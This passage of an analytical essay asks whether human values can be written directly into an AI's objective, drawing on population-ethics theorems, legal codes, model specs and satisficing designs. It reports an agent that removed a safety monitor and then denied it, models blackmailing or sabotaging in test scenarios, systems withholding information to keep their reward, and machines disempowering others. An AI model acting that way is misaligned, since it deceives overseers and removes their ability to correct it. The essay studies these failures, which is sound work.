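McDowell answered this argument in advance. He agreed that it is remarkable how well pupils handle new cases after so little teaching. But if they do it by extracting a universal formula, we have to explain how they guessed the formula from so few examples, which is at least as remarkable. He thought teaching works by sharpening people's sense of similarities that human nature already prepares them to notice. Dancy compares the process to learning the word "and", since competent speakers understand "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher" without finding a core meaning that covers both.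 Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication* also concludes that particularism remains viable despite the argument from Jackson and his colleagues.

McDowell's answer saves particularism as a view about moral reasons, but it doesn't rule out a code that a machine could use. He allows that there might be a physiological mechanism behind what people do. A complete description of that mechanism would reproduce their judgments, even if it mentioned nothing they would recognize as a reason. It would just be very long, since it would have to include the human nature that pupils bring to the lesson.

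*Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* calls a standard "surveyable" if its length and complexity are limited. The paper uses neural networks that classify moral cases to challenge Dancy, who had suggested that such networks might show how people judge without principles. Today's language models agree with people on many familiar moral questions, which is strong evidence that moral judgments follow a learnable pattern, but not evidence that the pattern is surveyable.

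### Four populations and a contradiction

A counterexample shows that one theory gives unwelcome answers. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved a stronger result about population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. He takes several conditions that each seem obvious and shows that no theory, including those nobody has thought of yet, can satisfy all of them.

In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas gives a three-line proof of one of these results. Suppose we measure how good a life is for the person living it, so that 100 is an excellent life, 0 is neutral, and 1, 2 and 3 are barely worth living. The numbers of people here are chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

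| World | People | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 100 |
| 2 | 1 million, plus 99 million others | 101, and 1 for the others |
| 3 | 100 million | 2 |
| 4 | 100 million | 3 |

World 2 seems at least as good as World 1, because everyone from World 1 is better off in World 2 and the extra people have lives worth living. Arrhenius calls this condition Dominance Addition.

World 3 seems at least as good as World 2. From World 2 to World 3, a million people lose 99 points each and 99 million gain 1 point each, so the total stays the same and the inequality disappears. Inequality Aversion requires only that the equal world be at least as good if enough people are worse off in the unequal one, regardless of the totals. If you think 99 million is too few, you can use a larger number.

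World 4 is better than World 3, because the same number of people are all better off. This is Egalitarian Dominance.

It follows that World 4 is better than World 1, so a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a million people with excellent lives. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. Most people reject it, but to do so they have to give up one of the three steps. Someone who cares about average welfare gives up the first, since the average falls from 100 to 2.

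Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, tries to rule out this response with a theorem about a worse result, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Given any population with excellent lives and any number of people in terrible suffering, the conclusion is that the suffering people, together with enough people whose lives are barely worth living, make up a better population than the excellent one. Someone who thinks suffering matters more than happiness might accept the first conclusion but reject this one. Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof of a version of this theorem and repaired it to reach a slightly weaker result.

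Someone could also resist the theorems by denying that small steps in welfare connect an excellent life to a dull one. Thomas notes that Inequality Aversion is more plausible if welfare comes in such steps, each worth about as much as a gram of chocolate. But if the best things in life belong to a higher category, no number of small gains to other people has to make up for losing them, and the second step of the proof fails. Many people will find this view harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion, but it isn't absurd.

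The problem also matters to non-specialists, because any reasonable moral theory has to deal with outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, as *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* (2021) points out. Sometimes the choice of theory makes no practical difference. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* raises the possibility that every theory favors the same climate policy. The theories would be less likely to agree on how a superintelligence should use a galaxy.

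Still, the theorems show only that every complete ranking puts some pair of worlds in an order that seems wrong. A maximizer might never have to choose between those two worlds, so the theorems don't show that every objective leads to disaster. Suppose a machine maximizes total welfare, an objective that implies the Repugnant Conclusion. If an excellent life at level 100 takes 20 units of resources and a dull life at level 3 takes 1 unit, excellent lives yield 5 points of welfare per unit and dull ones yield 3, so the machine creates excellent lives. If an excellent life takes 50 units, it yields only 2 points per unit, and the same ranking leads the machine to fill the universe with dull lives.

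The economist Tyler Cowen made a more general argument in 1996, which the forum post *Getting on a different train* explains. Suppose option A is better than option B in every respect except total utility, and you keep adding utility to B. Either B eventually wins, however terrible it is otherwise, or each extra unit of utility counts for less and less, until it counts for almost nothing. Cowen concludes that any theory that ranks every pair of options and gives utility some weight must accept one of these two results. The post favors dropping the requirement that every pair of options have a ranking.

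### Trading impossibility for uncertainty

Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) recommends something similar for machines. It argues that an AI making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have an objective that ranks all outcomes. The AI should sometimes be unsure which of two outcomes is better, and the impossibility theorems show how unsure it has to be.

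In one version, the machine can report that it can't compare two worlds. The example has four conditions: the three steps from World 1 to World 4, and the claim that World 1 is at least as good as World 4. At least two of them have to be uncertain. If the machine accepts all three steps, for example, it must rank World 4 above World 1, so it can't be uncertain about the fourth condition alone. Arrhenius's theorems allow incomplete rankings, but he counts a missing comparison as a violation if a condition requires it. Eckersley treats a missing comparison as a milder failure than a wrong one.

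In the other version, the machine assigns probabilities to the possible rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities that each condition is broken must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/4 or more. In general, if a theorem describes a cycle of n comparisons, some comparison has at least a 1/n chance of being wrong. Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion can be certain of all three steps, but nobody can consistently be more than 75 percent confident in each of the three steps and in the claim that World 1 is at least as good as World 4.

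Eckersley admits it is hard to say what an uncertain machine should do. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, or do research to settle the question, but none of these is ideal. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful machines with objectives that are certain and open-ended will nearly always try to disempower other agents, while uncertain machines will try to disempower only those that threaten a wide range of objectives.

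The second conjecture seems too hopeful without a rule for acting under uncertainty. Suppose a machine gives one theory a 60 percent chance and another 40 percent, then maximizes the weighted average of their scores. It is maximizing 0.6 × U₁ + 0.4 × U₂, which is a single objective with no uncertainty left in it. The uncertainty has to change how the machine acts, for instance by making it ask before it acts.

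None of this favors indirect normativity over direct specification. Eckersley points out that learning values from people doesn't avoid the theorems, because a learned objective that ranks every outcome must also violate one of their conditions. So must a ranking that a machine extrapolated from humanity's wishes. People could also write an uncertain objective by hand.

### Four explanations of the record

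Philosophers may have failed to codify ethics for several reasons, which are compatible with one another but have different consequences for direct specification.

| Explanation | Consequence for direct specification |
|---|---|
| No code exists | It fails at any length |
| A code exists but is long | Short texts fail, and long ones remain possible |
| Philosophers demanded short, exceptionless principles | It remains possible |
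| People disagree about the target | It remains possible, but no text will satisfy everyone |

Only the absence of any moral code would establish conclusion (c), that every direct specification fails, and that absence would also count against indirect normativity. A computer program is a finite set of rules. If no finite set of rules can reproduce good moral judgment, then no program can, including one that works out what humanity would want. Such a machine would have to keep asking people. Anyone who expects an AI to find the right values by itself already believes that a code exists in some form a machine can run, so they need to argue instead that people couldn't write it.

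The arguments about learning and practical wisdom suggest that ethics has a finite pattern, but not that the pattern is short, so they make a long code more likely than no code at all. Moral philosophy's failure is also better evidence for conclusion (b), which covers short, hand-written objectives, than the standard failed objectives are. Able people tried for centuries to find a short principle, their rivals checked the results, and anyone who succeeded would have become famous.

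There is no comparable record for long texts. Most moral philosophers wanted to explain what makes acts right, and a thousand pages of conditions and exceptions wouldn't do that even if every page were correct. Few of them tried to write such a text, so we can't treat its absence as a failed attempt. The literature usually goes about as far as Dancy's growing clause about promises, and he stopped because he thought the result would be pointless, not because he had shown that it would be wrong.

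Disagreement could explain much of moral philosophy's failure to codify ethics, even if somebody has already found a correct theory. Simon Knutsson rejects the common view that population ethics has no satisfactory theory, and thinks people dispute the proposed answers mainly because their intuitions differ. Some believe that one person's happiness can make up for another's suffering, and others don't. Arrhenius's conditions may then combine the convictions of people who never agreed, and a person who firmly rejects one of the conditions could write down a consistent view without feeling that anything was missing. Somebody would still have to decide whose view the machine gets, just as the designers of an extrapolation procedure would have to choose whose wishes to extrapolate.

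## Whether long rulebooks, legal codes and contracts do better

The standard failed objectives fit on one line, and most moral philosophers also looked for short principles. The law is the obvious place to look for evidence on whether a long text can succeed where a short one fails. Statutes, regulations and court decisions are long and cover almost everything people do, and in many countries they work well enough that most people rarely think about them.

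Bostrom considers a legal system perhaps the closest existing thing to a set of rules for a superintelligence acting in the world at large, but he doubts that its success would carry over. Legal systems developed through long trial and error, they govern societies that change fairly slowly, and legislators can revise laws that turn out badly. Most importantly, in his view, judges and juries disregard readings that the wording allows but the drafters obviously didn't want. These reasons all concern the people and institutions around the text, so the law's success is evidence for long specifications only if the text itself accounts for much of that success.

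### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. Cars are clearly vehicles, but it is less clear whether bicycles, roller skates or electric toy cars are. Hart said general words have an "open texture", meaning they apply clearly to familiar cases but leave room for reasonable disagreement about others.

The park's managers could write a longer rule that allows bicycles and any toy weighing less than 10 kilograms. If somebody then rides in on a motorized suitcase, the managers have to decide whether it is a toy. Each definition adds general words that have unclear cases of their own. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* makes the same point about Asimov's First Law. Designers might define "harm" so that it includes artificial comas, but other problems with vagueness would remain. People who draft laws also can't foresee every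 case a law will apply to.

Hart also thought that drafters' aims are partly undecided. The people who banned vehicles from the park wanted it to be quiet, but they never considered how much quiet they would give up so that children could drive toy cars, because the question hadn't come up. When it does, somebody has to make a new choice, because the old rule doesn't contain the answer. Hart wrote that people could settle every case in advance only if the world had a finite number of features and they knew all the ways those features could combine.

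Lon Fuller, one of Hart's critics, argued in 1958 that even plain cases depend on a rule's purpose. Suppose some veterans want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, but hardly anyone would think the rule should keep it out. The managers could add an exception for memorials, but someone would have to think of that exception first.

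These problems would rarely come up in a real park, because almost everyone arrives on foot or in an ordinary car, and the short rule settles both cases. Unclear cases matter much more when someone can gain by looking for them.

### A contract for peas

Contracts have gaps even when both sides want the deal to work. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare contracts to AI objectives. In one of their examples, a seller agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. If a hurricane destroys the crop, neither side intends for the seller to deliver anyway, and if the peas are rotten, the buyer shouldn't have to pay. The contract mentions neither possibility. The two sides could add a clause about hurricanes, but would then have to decide what happens if the storm destroys half the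 crop or only floods the road.

People leave such gaps partly because they can't think of everything, and partly because writing more isn't worth the trouble. Suppose a lawyer charges $50 for a clause about hail, and there is a one in 1,000 chance that hail would cause a $200 dispute. The clause saves 20 cents on average, so it makes sense to leave it out and let a court settle any dispute. The calculation would be very different for a superintelligence that could cause a catastrophe. Ordinary contracts are therefore poor evidence of how complete a text people could write if they had to.

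A contract sometimes works better without a term that would be easy to write. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite an economic model in which a school may get better teaching from a fixed salary than from a bonus for test scores. The bonus rewards only what the tests measure, so teachers spend less time teaching creative problem-solving. Adding a measurable good to an objective can similarly draw effort away from goods that nobody knows how to measure.

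Their main example is a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. The room was empty during training, but now a vase of water stands in the way, and the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A person with an equivalent contract would walk around the vase because she knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers say her contract has implied terms, which courts and shared customs supply.

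Designers could add a penalty for breaking vases. But perhaps the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people need urgently, and nobody cares about the vase. Or perhaps the vase is sacred, and the patients believe breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think building a community's particular norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that any robust solution will need machines that can consult norms outside their own reward, as the worker does.

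Language models have since learned much about such norms from human writing, and a current model's advice would very probably be to walk around the vase. This supports the conjecture, because the knowledge comes from outside the instructions. Designers who write instructions for such a model can therefore leave most of that knowledge out.

### Four million words of tax law

Taxpayers pay experts to search tax law for gaps, so tax codes are a closer match than most contracts for a text that a superintelligence would exploit. In 2012 the US tax code had almost four million words, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate, an official within the tax agency. At roughly one bit per letter, that is about 3 megabytes, a hundredth of the 0.3 gigabytes in one reading of Marklund and colleagues' theorem.

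A loophole can stay partly open for a century. Suppose you bought shares for $10,000 and they are now worth $6,000. If you sell them and buy them straight back, you still own the shares but can set a $4,000 loss against your other gains. At a tax rate of 20 percent, this saves $800 now, though you may owe more when you finally sell. In 1921, Congress disallowed the loss if the investor bought "substantially identical" securities within 30 days before or after the sale. Investors responded by buying something similar but not identical, such as a fund that follows a slightly different index. The rule also covered only stock and securities, so it left out cryptocurrencies, which the tax agency classified as property.

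As with Arbital's patches, people moved on to the next-best option. But this patch did help, because it ended the simplest version of the trick and made the others riskier. For example, an investor who switches funds has to accept a slightly different investment.

Courts can also close a loophole without changing the statute's wording. Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held valuable shares in another firm. If the company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, she created a new company in 1928, had the old one transfer the shares to it as a "reorganization", and dissolved the new company a few days later. This left her with the shares and a lower tax bill. Each step matched the wording of the statute. The Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935 because the new company had no business purpose and the transaction wasn't a reorganization within the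 meaning of the statute.

Several countries have turned this kind of reasoning into a general anti-avoidance rule. Britain's 2013 rule applies to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. A 2010 US law requires certain transactions to change the taxpayer's economic position meaningfully, apart from the tax saved, and to have a substantial purpose besides saving tax.

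These rules can cover schemes that no legislator has imagined, which a longer list of forbidden schemes can't. But "reasonable" and "meaningful" are much vaguer than "within 30 days". Britain's tax authority must consult an independent panel before applying the rule, and taxpayers can take the matter to court. After centuries of experience with precise drafting, legislators deliberately added a vague clause and relied on people to interpret it. A designer could tell an AI not to exploit loopholes, but that would work only if the AI could recognize loopholes and cared about avoiding them.

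Researchers have begun to automate the search for loopholes. In 2022, the law professor Andrew Blair-Stanek and the computer scientists Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed Shelter Check, a system that would search tax bills for them before legislators passed the bills. The following year, they tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on problems in tax law. It beat earlier systems but did poorly on simple questions about statutes the researchers had invented. In 2025, Holzenberger and two other colleagues presented a prototype that translates tax rules into a formal language for planning, and used it to expose avoidance schemes in a case study.

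A case study covers far less than a search of a whole tax code would, but models have improved enormously since GPT-3. Drafters can use the same tools to find gaps first, which helps as long as their tools are at least as good as those used to look for loopholes. Nobody drafting rules for a superintelligence could count on having tools that good. Tax law also keeps working despite its loopholes because a government that loses some revenue can still pay for schools while it amends the law.

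### Cyc and its thirty million rules

A tax code is written for readers who already know what a company, a child or a week is. In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat set out to write down this background knowledge by hand. His project, Cyc, expressed common-sense facts, such as that people can't be in two places at once, in formal logic so that a computer could draw conclusions from them. Lenat estimated early on that the job would take about 250,000 rules. By the time he died in 2023, Cyc had roughly 30 million, and the work had taken some 2,000 person-years and $200 million.

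An early failure shows why the number of rules in Cyc grew. Cyc was given a story about a man named Fred who was shaving with an electric razor. Its rules stated that people have no electrical parts, but it treated "Fred while shaving" as an object that included the razor, so it generated a question about whether Fred was still a person while he shaved. Its programmers could fix this with another rule, but nobody would have thought to write that rule beforehand.

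Cyc found some commercial uses, but it never became able to learn on its own by reading, as Lenat had hoped it would. Language models acquired much broader common sense from ordinary text, without anyone writing the rules.

Cyc's record is the best evidence available against writing a value specification entirely in code, since a machine that is unsure whether Fred is a person could hardly apply a rule against harming people. But Cyc is only one project, it dealt mainly with facts, and it took about a fifth of the 10,000 person-years that Grace imagined people spending on a description of human values. Its record is also much weaker evidence against a specification written in ordinary language for a machine that already understands the words.

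### A code without a court

Laws can leave much unsaid because other people work out the rest. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) describes how people who disagree deeply about values can still live under the same general rules, because decisions in particular cases settle what the rules mean in practice. For example, citizens with different theories of fairness can agree that a particular landlord broke the law.

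Legislators count on this when they write standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, alongside precise rules such as speed limits. *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI* compares standards to instructions that fill gaps at "run-time", when the facts are known. A speed limit alone isn't enough to guide a driver on an icy road, and a list of limits for every kind of weather would be impractically long.

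Legal codes depend on people to interpret, amend and enforce them. Gregory's scheme would have succeeded without judges, and without amendments investors could still claim a tax loss by selling their shares and buying them back the same afternoon. Even a perfectly drafted statute would restrain only people who already wanted to obey it if nobody enforced it. A superintelligence with a permanent rulebook that nobody else could interpret, change or enforce would have only the wording and its own reading to guide it.

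The designers might plan to keep those institutions. People often leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to renegotiate it when they know more or to have a court fill the gaps. The same approach could work for an AI that accepts corrections. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a capable system that expects people to rewrite its reward may withhold information from them to keep the reward it has. A contractor can also mislead a client, but the client can usually find another contractor or go to court.

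Of the three things the code would lack, AI itself might provide only interpretation. AI companies already rely on their models to interpret long documents about how the models should behave.

### Constitutions for language models

An early version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, from 2023, was a list of short principles, some of which drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In the much longer version of January 2026, Anthropic explains the reasons for its guidance and generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, apart from a few absolute prohibitions, such as one against helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

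OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. Developers use such documents to produce and grade training examples, so the text influences the model's habits, but no clause automatically affects what the model does.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped most of the detailed style rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Lawmakers gave similar reasons for adding general anti-avoidance rules to their tax codes.

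The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions of the Model Spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The absolute prohibitions and the basic order of authority are the same. Only the Spec can contain instructions at the highest level. Users can explicitly override some of the lower-level principles, and context alone can override the weakest ones. Mowshowitz still considers the Spec a set of principles for action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasizes character.

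In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI writes that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases people did not anticipate, but that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants may become paternalistic or worse. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

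OpenAI's approach is almost the reverse of coherent extrapolated volition. OpenAI states the values directly and relies on the model to understand them, but it does not want the model to replace people's actual decisions with extrapolated ones. Under the new Spec, models must also support human oversight, correction and shutdown, and must not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task, as Arbital's imaginary AI did when it built a separate agent to continue its work.

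Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are too easy because every consideration favors the same answer. Such examples give little guidance about what to do when honesty, kindness and caution conflict. Similarly, judges learn much more from hard precedents than from cases nobody would dispute.

### When the principles conflict

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for hard cases. They started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary use, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph with no caveats telling a company's board that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve its costs.

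Twelve models from four companies then answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each value. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models disagreed substantially in more than 70,000.

Differences between companies may only reflect different aims, so Zhang and colleagues also checked five OpenAI models against the version of the Spec published at the time. Three models from different companies judged compliance by majority vote. In a random sample of scenarios, all five models complied 76 percent of the time, which is fairly good for requests designed to create conflicts. All five failed in 1.1 percent of that sample, but in 5.1 percent of the scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed most.

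If five quite different answers all violate a document, the document may be impossible to satisfy. Zhang and colleagues found such cases. The Spec told models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to avoid giving out dangerous information. When a user who was plausibly a researcher asked for something risky, a model broke one of these principles whether it answered or refused. Muehlhauser and Helm had predicted such conflicts between rules.

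In other cases, the Spec gave too little guidance. All five models refused to help someone build a gun from household items, and some also suggested safer ways for the person to protect themselves. The judges passed every answer, although some were clearly more useful than others.

Some apparent conflicts are harder to attribute to the text. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a violation because the Spec told models to present any point on a spectrum of opinion. But whether vaccines do more harm than good is arguably a question of fact, in which case the principle about opinions doesn't apply. The dispute is about how to classify the case, as in Hart's park example.

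The judges often disagreed too. They flagged about 40 percent of answers on average. Judges who flagged answers at random at that rate would agree 52 percent of the time, since 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. The real judges agreed about 72 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42.

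In one disputed case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge passed a model's answer because everything in it was true, and another failed it because leaving out established theories made it misleading. More detailed rules could settle that question, but the judges would presumably find others to disagree about.

The study shows that a long, carefully written document can contain conflicts and gaps, but not that they are dangerous. The scenarios were designed to expose problems, the judges' errors may account for some of the violations, and both the models and the Spec have since changed. Human courts also disagree over hard cases, usually without disaster, though they can hear appeals.

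### Teaching the reasons

A model can also understand a document and fail to act on it. OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) states that, about a week before the revision, the company reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Such behavior is a failure of training or enforcement, and a better-worded rule against removing monitors would probably not have prevented it.

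In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of getting a model to behave well. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, in fictional situations where it could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misbehavior after different kinds of additional training.

| Additional training | Misbehavior |
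|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising users on their ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

Training on thousands of examples of correct behavior did little by itself. Adding the reasons for the behavior helped far more. The examples of advice matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though they showed people, rather than an AI, in difficulty. The resulting model also did better on a separate, broader audit. Training on cases close to the test improved the test score but not the results of such audits.

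Training on documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also lists research in which teaching a model the content of its specification before further training improves how that training generalizes. These results favor documents that explain their rules over bare lists of rules. But a 19 percent blackmail rate is still terrible, and Kutasov and colleagues point out that a model might learn to recite its constitution without internalizing it.

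Later experience has been less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because one method can generalize much better than another and still not well enough. Neither finding shows that the constitution states the wrong values. Someone who cites a model's misbehavior as evidence against direct specification first has to show that the model was following the text.

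### Using the laws people already have

Some writers would rather have AIs follow existing law than a company's document. *A case for AI safety via law* proposes that an AI should check any significant action against the applicable laws before taking it, and considers this a kind of direct specification in Bostrom's sense. People have already written these laws, tested them in millions of disputes and established which courts can overrule which. The laws also have some democratic authority. *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI* treats public law as good evidence of the values a society has legitimately endorsed, so designers would not have to choose a moral theory.

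However, the law mostly sets limits and leaves people to choose their own goals, so an AI would still need an objective. Many cruel acts are legal, and laws have sometimes required them. Legislators also wrote for people, who have limited time and money and can't copy themselves. In most countries, no law prevents someone from buying one farm after another, because nobody could buy them all. A superintelligence might obey every property law and still acquire most of the world's farmland before any legislature could react.

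A critic objected that the proposal claims to cover the full range of risks but sets aside the most serious one, that almost any goal gives a powerful machine reasons to gain more power. The proposal's author admitted struggling with what to say about superintelligence. If the law is only a constraint outside the machine's objective, Muehlhauser and Helm's worry applies, and the machine has reason to get around the law.

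AI may also change the institutions that make law work. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to become subjects of the law and to use contracts and courts for their own purposes. If these agents also drafted laws and decided cases, people could no longer assume that those interpreting the law were independent of those it was meant to restrain.

### What length buys

A longer text helps most in cases its authors foresaw. Two accountants who have never met can work out the same tax on the same salary because the tax code specifies the calculation. Detail also limits an interpreter's freedom and makes violations easier to detect. Zhang and colleagues could test OpenAI's models against the Spec only because it was specific enough for some answers to violate it.

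Extra rules also create more chances for conflict. Ten rules form 45 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500. Most pairs never conflict, but nobody can check all of them in every situation, so a long code needs a way to settle conflicts that its drafters missed. OpenAI uses an order of authority and the model's judgment, and legal systems use courts.

At the other extreme, the computer scientist Ernest Davis suggested a one-sentence rule in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a critique of Bostrom. He proposed choosing some admirable people who are now dead and telling the AI not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. They have to be dead so that the AI can't manipulate their opinions. The AI would learn about them from their biographies.

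Nearly all the content of this rule would come from the interpreter's knowledge of those admirable dead people. A current language model could apply it sensibly to blackmail or dopamine drips, but would have much less to go on with a galaxy of digital minds, about which those people left no opinions. A thousand extra pages might help with that case if whoever wrote them had considered it. Otherwise, the machine would again have to extend human judgments to something new.

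None of this establishes conclusion (c), that every direct specification fails at any length. No legislature has tried to write a code that works without courts, because none has needed to. Still, the record suggests that people are unlikely to get such a code right the first time, since even lawmakers with strong incentives to close every gap depend on judges. A text written for a capable interpreter has better prospects, but then most of what guides the machine is in the interpreter, which was trained rather than written. Gregory had to convince judges who gained nothing from her scheme. But if a superintelligence has the final say on what its own rules mean, its designers can't rely on the text, however long, until they know that it interprets the rules honestly.

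## Whether milder optimization makes imperfect objectives safe

Most of the disasters in the standard examples happen because a machine searches for the highest possible score. The machine that counted smiles rejected a plan to hire comedians, which was certain to yield 10 billion hours of smiling a day, only because freezing people's faces had a higher expected score. A machine with the same objective that stopped searching once it found a plan for 10 billion hours could have hired the comedians. The examples may therefore be better evidence against maximizing than against the objectives.

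In what researchers call mild optimization, a machine pursues its objective only up to a limit instead of maximizing it. If such a machine were safe with a hand-written objective, that would refute (c), which covers every degree of optimization. It would not refute (b), which covers only machines that maximize, but (b) would then matter much less.

A limit doesn't make every objective safe. A machine told to cut human suffering by at least half can still do so by painlessly killing everyone. Even the smiling machine could reach 10 billion hours by freezing about 420 million faces into smiles. A mild machine therefore needs some basis for choosing good plans over bad ones that also reach the limit.

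### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set target. If the target is 9 paperclips, a 90 percent chance of making 10 is enough.

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that satisficing offers little protection. Unless others punish maximizers, an agent that maximizes an objective will score at least as well on average as one that only satisfices it. A satisficer that can rewrite its own code will therefore often find turning itself into a maximizer an acceptable plan. This may also be easier than working out a complicated plan, and nothing in the satisficer's design discourages it.

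A commenter on the post describes a satisficer, Sally, that can reach its target only by becoming a maximizer. Sally needs an average of 9 paperclips and appears on a game show where the prize depends on a coin toss. If Sally loses the toss, the prize is 8. If Sally wins, the host offers 9, which Sally can turn down to get 10. A satisficer would take the 9, for an average of 8.5, which is too low. A maximizer would turn down the 9 and get 10, for an average of 9, so Sally becomes a maximizer before the toss.

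Other commenters object that a satisficer has no need to change if its present plan already reaches the target. That seems right, so the post's title overstates the argument. But the satisficer also has no reason to avoid becoming a maximizer. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers. This is too strong, because the danger depends on which acceptable plan the satisficer picks, and the definition doesn't determine that.

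Designers could instead put the limit inside the objective, so that only the first nine paperclips count. Armstrong's satisficer would accept a 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips, because the expected number is 10, whereas the capped agent would much rather have nine for certain. But the capped agent is still a maximizer, and it gains slightly from every increase in the probability that it has nine paperclips. It might therefore recount them endlessly, or get rid of anyone who could take one.

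Another comment, more relevant to long specifications, was that humans care about hundreds or thousands of things, and an agent that had to bring a large share of them up to an acceptable level would find it hard to neglect the rest completely. Armstrong replied that many targets reduce to one, since the agent can treat the worst shortfall as its only score. This is mathematically correct but doesn't answer the point, because a plan that gives people adequate health, friendship, freedom and knowledge probably leaves them with some privacy too, even if nobody listed it. If so, combining satisficing with a long list of values would be safer than using either alone.

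### A target with an upper end

A satisficer accepts any score above its target, so it accepts a maximizer's enormous score as readily as a modest one. Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed aspiration-based designs, in which the target is a range with both a lower and an upper limit. A user might ask for an average of 9 to 11 paperclips. The agent works out which averages it could still reach after each possible action, then chooses among its actions, at random if necessary, so that the overall average falls within the range. It also sets a suitable target for its next step. The method can handle several quantities at once without maximizing any of them.

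Many policies will usually meet such a target, so the designers add separate safety criteria to choose among them and steer the agent toward more cautious actions.

Safety depends largely on these criteria, because a mild target can still allow dangerous plans. Suppose the target is an average of exactly 10 paperclips. Plan A makes 8, plan B makes 12, and plan C seizes a factory and makes a million. Choosing A or B with equal probability gives an average of 10. Choosing C about once in 500,000 times and A otherwise gives the same average. Both policies meet the target, and only a safety criterion that counts seizing a factory as bad rules out the second. Somebody has to write that criterion, and it can have gaps too.

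### Drawing from the top 1 percent

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer gets its protection from a trusted source of actions instead. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which introduces Taylor's design, describes it as a way of making satisficing precise. It works in four steps:

1. Start with a base distribution of actions, such as everything a person might do in the same position, weighted by how likely the person is to do it.
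2. Rank the actions by their expected utility under the written objective.
3. Keep only the top fraction q of the distribution.
4. Choose one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to its original probability.

Suppose q is 1 percent and a person might choose any of 10,000 plans with equal probability. The quantilizer picks one of the best 100, so each of those plans now has a 1 in 100 chance instead of 1 in 10,000. No action can ever become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If the objective leaves out some harm, then

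expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution.

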